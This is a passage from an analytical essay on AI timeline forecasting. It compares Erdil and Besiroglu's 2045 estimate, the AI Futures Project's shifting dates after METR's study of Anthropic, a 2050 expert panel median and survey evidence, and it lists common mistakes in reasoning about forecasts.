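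Some of Erdil's predictions have already proved too slow. He had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year in about ten. By early 2025, a commenter on the dialogue expected the medal that year and the revenue in 2026. Erdil then shortened his median from 40 years to 30. He didn't shorten it further because he thought AI's ability to stay coherent and act on its own over long tasks was improving only at the expected pace. Cotra revised her forecast more, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected.

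### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for 2045

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, expected it about five years sooner. Erdil pointed out that no trend leads directly to full automation. Extrapolating from the share of the economy that AI had already automated would give a date centuries away, which he rejected.

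Besiroglu instead counted major competences. Over about ten years, developers had increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and coding. That was roughly one competence for every three orders of magnitude. He suggested that AI might still lack coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound. But he thought compute could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of world output.

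How late a date this gives depends on how many competences are missing and on what happens to software when compute slows. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for five years, which is about three and a half orders of magnitude, and then only as fast as chips improve, at 1.49-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. The wait from 2025 is then roughly:

| Competences still missing | Software slows along with compute | Algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year | Software progresses twice as fast |
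|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Two | 19 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| Three | 37 years | 16 years | 9 years |

This table is a reconstruction; Besiroglu did not present this calculation. In the last two columns, each competence requires three orders of magnitude more compute, plus the 27-fold efficiency gain that accompanied such an increase in the past. Erdil's date of 2045 is consistent with two missing competences if software progress depends on compute, and is within a few years of the date for three if it doesn't. If only one is missing, the date is nearly the same whether or not software progress depends on compute.

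The weak point is that nobody has defined what counts as one competence. A forecaster who divided the past decade into six smaller advances would get a different figure for the compute needed per advance. Reasoning models are also evidence against a fixed compute requirement, since their early versions gained as much on some tests as ten times more training compute would have given.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

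The AI Futures Project's dates are almost two decades earlier than Erdil's, but they have moved both earlier and later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the group's April 2025 scenario, in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Kokotajlo's median was already about a year later than the scenario. The group's rebuilt model of December 2025 then added 3 to 5 years, largely because its estimate of how much AI speeds up research was lower.

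Two months later, the scenario looked too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that this average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group estimated that AI had helped with research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted.

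The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how they estimated the distance to that milestone (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

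They came to prefer a measure based on the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus one. Kokotajlo guessed that this factor would be 2 in mid-2026 and 20 for the Automated Coder, so the measure has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. This would take about 17 months if each doubling takes four months, and just over two years if each takes six. The new method changed the dates only slightly.

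The large change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a post of his that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Because this milestone comes later than the Automated Coder, comparing August's headline with November's understates the change.

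The estimate of how much AI already speeds up progress moved the dates. Lifland and colleagues also put this speedup at 1.7-fold on METR's figures. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They estimate that the speedup is five months ahead of the original scenario. Their assumption about it had also pushed the dates back in December 2025, so most of the group's shifts in both directions come from a quantity that researchers still measure badly.

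In November, the group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
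| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All of these methods use either METR's estimate or data from Anthropic and its employees, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method also keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model failed to predict the speedup because its structure is wrong, those simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May as well gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why their model was wrong.

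Others used the same evidence to change different assumptions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: a higher capability score adds research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort raises the score. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, the third a bit stronger, and the second only slightly stronger.

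The second link hardly moved because a doubling of the pace is consistent with compute capping progress at several times today's pace. The study also can't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI caused the speedup have to conclude that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

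He is therefore less confident than the AI Futures Project that automated research would keep accelerating, though he agrees that full automation is closer. Mowshowitz likewise thinks earlier dates are justified but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The AI Futures Project and Erdil differ mostly because they disagree about how many abilities AI still lacks and whether software can improve quickly once compute growth slows. Their different milestones explain little of the gap. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so it places that milestone soon after the Superhuman AI Researcher. Erdil said in 2023 that he didn't expect AI to automate research without also being able to do an AI laboratory's other work, so he too would put the milestones fairly close together.

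Reliable work on long tasks is the most useful thing to watch, because Besiroglu listed long-range coherence as missing and the group's dates require it soon. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, or nearly seven doublings. If the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time starts doubling every few months, the gap could close in about two years. If that length stays near 15 minutes throughout 2027, AI probably still lacks at least one important competence.

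### A panel median of 2050

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100.

The condition makes the median date earlier than it would otherwise be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 35%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 71% (50% divided by 70%), which could be decades after 2050. Removing the condition therefore widens the gap with the AI Futures Project.

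The definition works in the opposite direction. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects about 4 more years until AI clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and about 10 more until it actually does half of knowledge work. A stricter definition could explain several years of the panel's delay, and a reader who confused ability with use could add a decade. But the definition can't explain most of the gap, because the AI Futures Project thinks AI that can automate all white-collar work may well arrive before 2028.

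The next steps of the procedure are harder with a panel. A median date comes without a compute requirement or growth rates, and the experts behind it may have had different reasons for their answers. The panel also answered before METR published its study of Anthropic. One can instead ask forecasters what they would think if they saw particular evidence.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. They told participants to compare models with different abilities by imagining how a panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value.

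The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds fell from 2.9 to less than 1.2.

Evidence of automation narrowed the disagreement only when it was both surprising and convincing to the sceptical side. Neither group would have learned much from AI scoring above people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

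With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed these medians noticeably, but they give some idea of how far the 2026 panel might move. If strong evidence of automation multiplied a sceptical forecaster's odds of AGI by 2030 by the same factor of 2.5, a 5% chance would become 12%. Even after that large revision, the forecaster would be far from the AI Futures Project's estimate.

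METR's study of Anthropic is weaker evidence than the month-long projects in the survey, because it found that AI helps people do research, not that it outperforms them. It also doesn't settle the survey's question, which concerns progress over two full years beginning no later than the start of 2027. The two studies also use different starting points. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, but the ECI was rising about half as fast before that year. Doubling the later pace may therefore count as more than a doubling by the survey's standard.

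Recent results give some reason to prefer earlier dates than the sceptical groups chose. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who underestimated progress on benchmarks should now expect AI to reach any given score earlier than they had forecast, but they may still be right that the benchmarks leave out much of what AGI requires.

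### Mistakes that resemble disagreements

Two forecasters who give different dates may be predicting different milestones, and asking each to date the other's milestone usually reveals this. If the first forecaster predicts 2034 for their own milestone and 2044 for the second forecaster's, and the second forecaster agrees, they did not disagree.

Counting an algorithmic gain twice is harder to notice, because the forecast can look reasonable until someone tests it against the past. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, including gains from better data, and the index has risen 45 points in three years. A forecaster who adds a separate 1.5-fold gain for data would calculate that it should have risen almost 52. If they then lower the value of each tenfold increase to fit the past, the error no longer shows. It reappears when one input slows, because the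 forecaster has counted the same progress under both data and algorithms.

A company that is behind the frontier can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up, so a forecaster should check where the company's trend started. A milestone 60 index points away would take about two years at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, but more than four at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, a forecaster should extend Anthropic's pace only for as long as its budget can keep growing that fast.

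One can check whether a forecast extends a growth rate past its limit by calculating the money, electricity or chips it would require at the forecast date. For example, if training costs kept growing at their present rate, a training run in 2035 would cost $200 trillion. A forecast for 2028 can use that rate without much trouble, but one for 2040 can't, even if the rate has been measured perfectly.

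The last mistake is to assume that people who agree about the inputs agree about the forecast. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil endorsed the same rate of algorithmic progress and still gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. Forecasters can also agree about acceleration but disagree about its effects. In the 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of a threefold acceleration if AI could do month-long research projects. But for catastrophes and drastic changes in energy use, the experts' median probabilities were above 18% and the superforecasters' below 0.5%. Assuming even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.
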